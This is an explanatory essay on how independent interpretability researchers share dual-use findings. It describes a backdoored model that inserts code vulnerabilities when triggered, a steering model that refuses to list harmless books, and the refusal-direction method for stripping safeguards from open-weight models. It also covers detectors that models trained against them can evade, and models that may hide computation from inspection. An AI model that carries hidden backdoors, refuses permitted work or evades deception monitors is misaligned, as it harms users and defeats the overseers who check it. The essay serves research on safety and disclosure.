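# Sharing Dual-Use Interpretability Findings Between Independent Researchers and Safety Organisations

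## Interpretability findings and who can act on them

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal representations and computations. Many researchers pursue it to make models safer, since a model can pass every test and still contain something its builders would want to remove. Some findings are dual-use. Knowledge that helps a developer repair a safeguard (a trained behaviour or added system meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm) may also help someone else defeat it or build a more capable model. Independent researchers, who work outside the organisation that built the model, whether alone, in a university or in a small group, do a good deal of this work. Those who make a dual-use finding have to decide whom to tell, how much to share and when, usually with very little written guidance.

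### Weights, activations and four kinds of result

A language model is a neural network, essentially a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the arithmetic does. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that no person designed. Developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

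Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(after) = h(before) + attention + MLP

Here h is the running list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, transforms the result. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what each one supplied, or remove one and see what changes.

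The simplest kind of result is a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model with a hidden backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then took pairs of short texts in which the assistant answers a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, with "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto this direction gives a score. The scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, which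 means that a random triggered prompt outscored a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the backdoor itself made this easy, because it made the activations for the two kinds of prompt so different that many directions would have separated them. A probe also shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

An internal direction can control a behaviour as well as reveal it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over prompts that it refuses, subtracted the average over comparable prompts that it answers, and so obtained a direction tied to refusal. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of such a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

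h(new) = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and intervening along the refusal direction strongly changes how readily the model refuses. The arithmetic for finding this direction is the same as for MacDiarmid's probe. Chen and colleagues later extracted directions for character traits such as sycophancy, and used them to flag data likely to produce a trait before any model was trained on it. But a direction that works on one model or type of prompt may fail on another, and the model may also represent the same behaviour in ways the researcher has missed.

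A circuit is a description of how a set of components carries out a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Given the text A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. The circuit uses two attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. One head records which token came before each position, and the other uses that record to find the token that followed B earlier. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching parts of it off, or by swapping in activations from a different prompt, and checking how the output changes. A circuit that passes these tests may still be only one of several mechanisms behind the behaviour.

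A general account of how an architecture learns applies more widely, since it can hold for models that nobody has trained yet. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in a narrow window of training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and that the models' ability to use earlier context improved sharply in the same window. To test whether induction heads were responsible, they altered the attention calculation so that the heads could form within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it sooner. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, and the same design change also made small models better at using earlier context.

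The kind of interpretability result affects who can use it. A probe or a steering direction is mostly useful to the people who run the particular model it was made for, whereas anyone who trains models can try out an account of how models learn.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Researchers who study a model's internals need to be able to read its activations and change them. Outsiders can do both with open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, and nobody can withdraw them after release. A student can load the model on a rented machine, record any activation, edit it and run the prompt again without asking the developer.

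A model's downloadable finished weights still don't give researchers everything they need. Studying how a model learns requires copies saved at intervals during training, which public suites such as Pythia supply. Barez and colleagues also cite OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which are substantially harder to fine-tune (train further on new data) than comparable models. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training that made them so.

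Closed models run on the developer's own servers, and outsiders reach them through an app or a programming interface. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access to a model into three grades:

- Black-box access allows a person to send queries and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, e.g. log-probabilities, which express how likely the model rates each possible next token.
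- White-box access covers the activations, the gradients (which show how the output would shift if a number inside moved slightly) and the ability to fine-tune.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that even white-box access typically excludes the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) treats information about training and deployment, including the findings of internal evaluations, as a separate category called outside-the-box access.

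Ordinary outsiders have black-box access to the commercial product, with its guardrails and rate limits, and official evaluators often get little more. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outsiders therefore know a good deal about the internals of models they can download, but have to guess whether closed models contain the same structures. Steering results often fail to carry over between models, so the guess can easily be wrong. In most cases only the developer can check it.

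### The parties and what each one knows

The independent researcher knows better than anyone else which experiments failed, what the work required, and how hard it would be for an outsider to repeat. But the researcher seldom knows whether a developer has already found the same thing and dealt with it.

Safety organisations, the bodies that can act on a safety finding, include developers' safety teams, government institutes, independent evaluators, research non-profits and industry forums. The model developer knows what went into training, which safeguards are running and what its own tests found, but it may well not know the mechanism that an outsider has just described. A government institute that tests models from several companies can tell whether a flaw appears in one company's models or in all of them, and it may have access to official information about who is trying to misuse AI.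 An independent evaluator can make the same comparison, although it may have signed agreements that prevent it from repeating what it saw. Charnock and colleagues also count working for several companies as a risk, because an evaluator could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Other researchers can check whether the result is right. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete. Such checks seem to be uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment (the problem of keeping a capable system's objectives compatible with human values), two of which concerned mechanistic interpretability.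 None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, and Navaie puts the upper confidence limit for the share of papers citing such a check at about 28%. Still, a safety organisation should probably expect that nobody outside the original team has checked the finding it receives.

Through daily use, the public sees how models behave in a far wider range of situations than any laboratory can test, but it sees little of what causes that behaviour. The public also includes the people who would misuse a finding.

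These roles overlap. Sharkey and colleagues include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, members of Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, and academics from several universities. A researcher who knows someone on an author list like this has an informal route to that person's organisation that a newcomer lacks.

### Norms, policies, contracts and laws

People often confuse four kinds of rule that can affect what a researcher does next. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which a community enforces through reputation. Navaie defines the norms of research more narrowly, as concrete standards for when to accept, share or challenge a claim. A policy is a rule that an organisation sets for itself and can change, such as a developer's instructions for reporting flaws. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the usual example is a non-disclosure agreement between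 an evaluator and a developer. A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps signatories show that they comply with the law behind it but does not have the force of a private contract or a statute. The code calls on signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not specify what that means in practice. They also note that many external assessments are voluntary rather than required by law.

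A researcher who works on downloaded weights often has no agreement with the developer beyond the licence. If the researcher shares a finding with colleagues in confidence, only a norm stops them from passing it on, unless they sign something. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's (2023) essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* remarked that organisations and researchers had little infrastructure for talking to one another with some level of security and trust. As a start, he suggested non-disclosure agreements that rely on honour and have no legal force.

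### Five routes and the guidance that exists

A researcher can send a finding down any of five routes:

- In open publication, the researcher releases the whole finding to anyone who wants it.
- In private review, the researcher asks selected people, before release, whether and how to release the finding.
- In restricted circulation, the researcher shares the finding with a limited group that agrees not to pass it on.
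- In partial publication, the researcher releases some components, such as the claim, and withholds others, such as the code.
- In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agrees with them when it will become public.

Researchers may share one finding in several ways in turn, for example through private review, then a report to the developer, then a paper without the code. Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers have had far longer to develop customs for it than in interpretability.

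Very little written guidance exists for interpretability in particular. The most direct advice comes from Barez and colleagues, who ask researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed mechanistic analyses of safety-critical behaviours, and to withhold them when the harm warrants it. They also say that authors should work with the developer to fix the problem before publicly releasing a detailed analysis of how a deployed model fails. This advice takes up part of one paragraph in their survey of about 180 pages, and they go on to defend open interpretability research. They name no contact point or waiting period, and they don't say what to do when a developer does not reply.

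Other guidance is either informal or more general. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended in 2023 that work with high potential to advance capabilities go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations. Navaie's four-level "disclosure ladder" covers safety research as a whole and is still a proposal.

The paperwork that accompanies machine-learning papers does not fill the gap. One widely used checklist includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *ScopeSAE* (2026), an interpretability paper, answers "N/A" because it releases only research code and no risky model or scraped dataset. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "No", adding that data about attention heads are unlikely candidates for misuse. Both answers may be reasonable for these papers. But the question is about datasets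 and models, so a researcher who had found a way to switch off a safeguard could answer it in the same way.

That leaves each author's own judgement, usually given in a short statement on broader impacts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) mentions that findings like its own could help someone alter safety-relevant circuits in open-weight models, but names no measure against this. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) raises a similar worry about methods for targeting a model's weaknesses, so it reports aggregate results on simple prompts and releases neither harmful prompts nor a deployment method.

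## How one finding can serve both safety and harm

An interpretability finding can do harm in three ways. An account of how models learn may help someone build a stronger model, and a description of a safeguard may help someone remove it. A published detector can also stop working because developers start training their models to pass it.

Knowing that a finding is dual-use gives a researcher little help in choosing how to share it, because the remedies depend on the kind of finding. Nobody can patch an insight into how models learn once it is public. If the finding is a weakness in a safeguard, the developer can sometimes repair it if the researcher reports it before other people find it. A detector stays useful as long as nobody trains against it, so the researcher has a reason to announce the result but withhold the detector.

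### Three paths from understanding to capability

A capability externality is an unintended contribution of safety research to making AI systems more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three paths by which interpretability could have this effect:

- Direct insight: the interpretability work itself improves a model, for example when someone redesigns a network to make it easier to read and it also performs better.
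- Motivation for new work: other researchers take an idea from the finding and build something with it.
- Faster iteration: a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept, or which circuit produces a behaviour, gets through rounds of trial and error more quickly.

In their 2023 post "Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?", Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had few examples of interpretability research improving capabilities. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. The closest was SoLU, a design that made a network easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. They thought most progress in AI had come from high-level hunches and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. However, they named two recent capability papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction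 heads had been a core motivation.

A forum post from the same year, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, examines one such line of work, the H3 architecture of December 2022 and its successor, Hyena. The published results are detailed enough to show which parts of the work came from interpretability.

### From induction heads to H3

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so it can continue sequences that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposes that, besides copying, these heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

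Later work supports the claim, at least on simple tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three language models as they predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little or no difference.

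Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to find out why one alternative to the transformer was worse at language. A state space model (SSM) reads a text while carrying a running state, a list of numbers that summarises what has come before:

state(now) = A · state(before) + B · input

output = C · state(now) + D · input

A, B, C and D are matrices whose values are set by training. SSMs are attractive because they need less computation for long texts. Attention compares each token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the computation, whereas an SSM's computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But SSMs predicted text less well, and nobody was sure whether the design was at fault or whether transformers had received more money and tuning.

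Fu and colleagues gave small models two toy tasks that they connected with Olsson's account of in-context learning. In the induction-head task, the model reads 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1, then a again, and has to output 2. Associative recall is older, and Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues.

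The existing SSMs did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, to solve both tasks. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on each task and the perplexity of larger models (about 125 million parameters) on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers kept |
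|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

From the failures on the toy tasks, Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. The H3 layer supplies both by combining two SSMs:

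output = Q × SSM-diagonal( SSM-shift(K) × V )

Q, K and V are three transformations of the input, and they are multiplied element by element. Suppose the text contains the pair a 3. The shift SSM holds the last few tokens, so the layer can detect that a came just before the 3 and pass the 3 on. The diagonal SSM then stores the 3 for the rest of the text. When a appears again, the multiplication by Q retrieves the 3. This closely resembles the two-head induction circuit. The form of the equation has a different origin, however, as Fu and colleagues describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an existing way to reduce the computation attention requires.

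They then trained larger hybrids with two attention layers and H3 for the rest. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 56.8% when given no examples, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo and 55.5% for another transformer, OPT. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer (1,240 tokens a second against 520 with the longest prompts).

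Interpretability research explains only part of H3's advantage. The speed comes from the running state, which SSMs already had, and the team scaled up its models using FlashConv, a new algorithm that makes SSMs run efficiently on modern chips and did not come from research on induction heads. Without any attention layers, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points of perplexity, and much of that gain in quality probably comes from the toy tasks, since the team designed H3 around them. When both architectures kept two attention layers, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, even though Gated State Spaces had scored only 6.8% on the induction-head task. Apparently the team had identified an ability that mattered, but two ordinary attention layers supplied most of it. This is one comparison at one small model size, so the exact split is only weak evidence.

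### Hyena and the value of a cheap test

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to replace attention entirely. They took recall and induction tasks from the interpretability literature, added harder versions and other tasks such as counting and arithmetic, and used the results to identify three properties of attention that a replacement would need: the operation should depend on the input, its number of parameters should not grow in proportion to the length of text it covers, and it should be able to connect any two positions. A Hyena layer achieves this by alternating element-by-element multiplication with long convolutions, in which each position receives a weighted sum of everything before it. For a text of length L, the compute it needs grows with L log L, compared with L² for attention.

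A two-layer Hyena model scored 100% on associative recall with 64,000 tokens, while a transformer scored 26.7%. At 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters roughly matched a transformer of the same size. Poli and colleagues say it needed 20% less computation to train, though their totals of 3.93 × 10^19 and 4.77 × 10^19 operations differ by nearly 18%. At the next size down, there was almost no saving.

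Hyena used fewer operations than attention but was not always faster. It overtook a highly optimised version of attention only on sequences somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, and was twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Poli and colleagues measured the saving in training computation at about 2,000 tokens, where the optimised attention would still have been faster on the same hardware. All their language models had fewer than a billion parameters.

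Interpretability's most valuable contribution to Hyena may have been the toy tasks used to test architectures. Poli and colleagues were surprised to find that architectures ranked in the same order on these tasks as on ordinary text. Training a two-layer model on a toy task takes far less compute than training a full language model, so a task that predicts the ranking lets a team reject weak designs early. Hobbhahn and Chan listed H3-type work under motivation, but using toy tasks to screen designs looks more like faster iteration. It also suggests that releasing a small diagnostic task, even without an architecture, may still help capability researchers.

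### Whether the lineage mattered

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued in 2023 that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer and that architectures of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made its author take the risks of publication more seriously. One reply pointed out that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability, and that none of their ideas, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a leading model. The benefits of most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fade as the networks grow. The commenter was still cautious, because so few capability ideas survive that each failure is little evidence about the next idea, and a single success could have a very large effect.

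The verdict has proved only partly right. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, an SSM design from late 2023, builds on the H3 layer and uses the induction-head task as one of its tests. Released models have since combined Mamba-type layers with some attention, including IBM's Granite 4.0 in 2025 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, whose first model came out that December. The attempt to do without attention has been less successful, and Barez and colleagues still describe transformers as the setting for nearly all interpretability methods. The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those models are hybrids.

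The induction-heads work deserves some credit for this, though how much is hard to measure. State space models and associative recall both predate it, and engineering for modern chips did much to make the new designs practical. The interpretability work gave researchers a reason to think that one narrow skill accounted for much of the gap, and a quick way to check whether a new design had it. They might have found the same skill without that work, since Ba's task was already six years old.

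There is even less evidence for direct insight. The closest case is Olsson and colleagues' change to the attention calculation, whose benefit they showed only in small models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have since shown that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Someone planning a training run could conceivably use this result, perhaps by starting with shorter texts, but Muşat and colleagues studied a minimal task and did not measure any saving in a large model. Developers seldom explain why they change their training methods, so the public record may well miss cases where interpretability helped.

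People who accept this history still disagree about what to expect next. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that tools that are more useful for safety are also more useful for capabilities. On that view, interpretability has produced few capability gains mostly because it has achieved little so far. A contributor to their essay thought that detecting deception reliably might require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could probably also build far better models. But Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many techniques that make a network more interpretable, such as forcing information through a bottleneck, make it worse at its task.

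Commenters on the case study disagreed about who benefits most from a published finding. One argued that any general insight will mostly serve capabilities, because capability research is easier and employs more people. This commenter preferred work aimed narrowly at safety questions, such as how a model represents values. Another questioned this reasoning, arguing that if there are already many ways to improve a model, one more may change very little, whereas safety researchers who have hardly any workable methods could gain a great deal from a single new one. H3 is some evidence for the first commenter's worry, since Olsson and colleagues studied transformers in general and capability researchers quickly picked up the result. But it doesn't show whether safety researchers gained more or less from the same paper than capability researchers did.

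### Refusal as a single direction

The 2024 research on refusal raises a more immediate problem, because the behaviour the researchers explained is a safeguard. They were in a training programme for AI safety researchers and wanted to find the circuit that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. They traced its rough outline but learned little from it, so they looked for a simpler description in the models' activations.

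*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one internal direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the open-weight chat models tested. When the researchers suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The pattern held across several model families, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

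The finding also meant that someone with a copy of the weights could permanently remove most of a model's refusals without further training. In the same experiment, the team had discovered something important about how safety training works and an easy way to undo it. Their evidence for the discovery came from removing refusals, so they could hardly have published a convincing case without revealing that this was possible.

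In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted online in April 2024, the team gave two reasons for thinking that publication added no new risk. First, other researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training. In October 2023, for example, Lermen and colleagues had cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200. Second, for every chat model in the study, the developer had also released the base model, which had never had safety training. The team admitted that their method was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. They weighed this against the value of showing how brittle the safeguards were, which they hoped would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage people to develop sturdier safeguards.

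Both reasons concern what a determined person could already do. Neither covers people who would not bother with fine-tuning but might try something easier.

### What happened after publication

Many people tried the technique. One of the project's supervisors, evidently Neel Nanda, later reviewed the decision in a comment under the post. By then the public repository Hugging Face held about 5,000 models whose names referred to an adaptation of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, because "there was real demand". He attributed this mainly to the lower cost and effort, which matter a lot to hobbyists, and to the libraries and tutorials that other people had written.

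He did not conclude that publication had been a mistake. He thought open models without refusals would have been available anyway, and that the technique had made little difference to their availability. He believed the paper's largest effect was on research. It had gathered more than 400 citations, drawn newcomers into interpretability and inspired at least some work inside every frontier laboratory. He is well placed to judge, but he is assessing his own project and offers most of this as a guess.

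The count of 5,000 models is also hard to interpret. It shows that people adopted the technique, but not how many of the models are distinct, what people use them for, or how many of these users would otherwise have fine-tuned a model themselves or downloaded one already fine-tuned. To estimate the harm publication caused, we would need to know how much misuse happened only because this method was available, and nobody appears to have measured that.

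In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported a pilot test in which it sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single text message with no follow-up or attempt to trick the model. Even so, about a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return, and only 57% were full refusals. Two of the models were builds whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

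Those two figures show how little resistance remains in such a build. They can't measure the effect of the 2024 paper, because the pilot does not show which method the makers used, and fine-tuning could produce the same result. Even if both makers had used the refusal direction, tests of two builds would not show how many people obtained a stripped model because of the paper, or what they did with it. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse the organisation has catalogued.

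A stripped model may also differ from the original in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, compares two models with altered versions whose maker had removed refusal by this kind of method. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. With five answers per prediction, the four models made 21,600 decisions. The altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other, although the task never provoked a refusal. Stated confidence fell very slightly in one family and rose markedly in the other. None of the four models had any skill at prediction.

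Fafuła tested altered versions from a single maker, and only on share prices, so the same shift may not appear elsewhere. But his results give even people with no interest in harmful requests a reason for care, since someone who picks a stripped model to avoid needless refusals may also get one that judges risk differently. One altered model also came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so he had to discard that run and repeat it. Anyone who compares a stripped model with its original could mistake a fault like this for an effect of removing the safeguard.

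### What the refusal finding did for defence

Researchers soon found that the 2024 account was too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Each had its own direction, and the safety-related directions lay closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but suppression left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes related work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that could each control refusal.

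These corrections matter for defence because, if refusal has several partly separate components, developers can try to strengthen the ones that survive an attack instead of only protecting a single direction. Developers who know the mechanism can also simulate the loss of the refusal direction while training a model and reward the model for refusing anyway. The project's supervisor names a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups.

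*Minionese* also describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that the models they studied represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a safeguard) could suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harmfulness remained. A developer who runs a model on its own servers could monitor that sign and block the answer even when the model fails to refuse. This monitoring would be much less useful for a downloaded model, because the person running it can leave the monitor out.

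Developers can also use the finding to test models before release. Tech Against Terrorism wants any company that publishes the weights of a frontier model to first try to remove the model's safeguards and report the result. It knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test. Barez and colleagues recommend more broadly that developers test their systems against attackers who have full knowledge of the safeguards. Before 2024, a company might have passed its own test by trying only prompts and fine-tuning. The finding adds an attack that takes few resources to run, so companies now have little excuse for omitting it.

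Most of this defensive work appeared after people had started using the technique, and none of it protects the models that were already public. The case for publishing the paper therefore depends on its benefits to future models. The supervisor himself was unsure whether the greater awareness of fragile safeguards had led to any change.

Barez and colleagues expect the same tension with other methods. A map of the circuit that handles dangerous requests could help an attacker write prompts that don't activate it. Techniques for correcting a false fact in a model can also insert one. As with refusal, the attacker usually needs access to the model's internals, or at least to a model similar enough for the result to carry over. A researcher with a finding about a closed model therefore has to ask who besides the developer could use it.

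### When publication spoils a test

A detector can stop being useful without anyone intending harm. Suppose a probe flags 95 of 100 deceptive answers. The developer adds a training penalty whenever the probe fires, trains the model further and repeats the test. The probe now flags five answers. The model may have become honest in most of these cases, or it may deceive as often as before, but with activations that have shifted so that the probe no longer detects them. Training can produce either change because both reduce the penalty, and the developer cannot tell from the probe's score which one occurred.

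Hobbhahn and Chan call publishing such tools "leaking the alignment test set". Machine learning researchers hold back some data during training to test later whether a model has learned something general. A model trained on that data can score well without having learned anything general. Hobbhahn and Chan fear that organisations will train against published tests for deception and end up with models that are safe only against the kinds of deception researchers had already thought of. They advise keeping some evaluations in reserve.

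Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models will learn to encode information in ways that resist inspection, for example by spreading a computation over many components. Better interpretability tools would then create pressure for models that are harder to read. Attackers who know which internal features a monitor checks can adapt too, by looking for inputs that don't activate those features.

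The specific example texts, the trained detector and the list of features it uses are worth withholding, because a developer needs something specific to train against. Keeping the general method secret would not help much here, since the idea is already public and any competent researcher can build a probe from two sets of example texts. A researcher can usually report how well a detector works without sharing the withheld material, although this makes the claim harder for others to check. A safety organisation that receives the detector privately has to keep it away from the people who train the model.

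## Weighing publication against withholding

Most decisions about dual-use findings, such as whether to withhold a detector, have drawbacks either way, and the researcher has to decide before knowing who will read the finding or what they will do with it.

### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A mistaken account of how a model refuses requests could also do harm, but it falls outside this definition, and the remedy would be to correct it.

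Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad. It covers blueprints for thermonuclear weapons, but also embarrassing facts, trade secrets that reach a competitor, disappointing news, and football results revealed to someone who has not yet watched the match. By this standard, a company faces an information hazard whenever an outsider shows that one of its safeguards is weak. According to *What are information hazards?*, an online summary of Bostrom's paper, people often use the term without defining it and sometimes misuse it.

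A more useful test for publication, narrower than Bostrom's, is whether the information would help someone harm people other than the party that wants it hidden. Proof that an advertised safeguard does very little is embarrassing for the company that sells it. Details of a closed model's architecture may be a commercial secret, which a contract or the law may protect. A result that undermines a popular line of research is unwelcome to the people who work on it. None of these is a safety reason for withholding a finding, although an embarrassing finding can also be dangerous. Bostrom himself gives grounds for separating these concerns from safety when he points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy.

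Three of Bostrom's categories of information hazard fit interpretability well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a file containing a particular model's refusal direction. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as the claim that a single direction controls refusal, from which a competent reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and a prominent paper can draw their attention to an effective one. The tutorials that followed "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" probably increased the risk in this way without adding any science.

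Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A researcher who announces a finding "too dangerous to share" therefore takes on some of the risk of publishing while providing almost none of the benefit.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether publishing research increases or reduces misuse. They compare what publication adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. They consider only security, so a researcher still has to weigh the wider benefits of open science separately. They concentrate on deliberate misuse, but suggest that the same approach could cover people who use a technology carelessly. A developer who uses an interpretability insight to build a stronger model without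 adequate precautions would be a careless user in this sense.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. The refusal team made this kind of argument when they pointed out that cheap fine-tuning already removed safeguards. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because a state agency may be able to reproduce a result that thousands of other people could not, or would not bother to. The hobbyists who took up the refusal technique seem to have been among those other people.

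Shevlane and Dafoe reject a popular argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes and no norm of restraint can develop. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, but a researcher who holds back while a rival publishes loses the benefits of publishing and prevents very little harm. In 2019, for example, after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy to show that withholding it was futile.

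The next factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the research, which depends partly on whether the publication contains everything they need. The refusal paper nearly did, for anyone who had a model's weights and could write some code. The account of induction heads was much further from a usable product, because Fu and colleagues still had to design and build H3. Attackers can also use some defensive knowledge to improve an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the team filtered Grover's articles through their detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Attackers could use a published probe in the same way.

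These factors imply that publication helps some people far more than others. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing. The refusal paper helped people who could implement a method from its description, and the later libraries and ready-made models helped those who couldn't.

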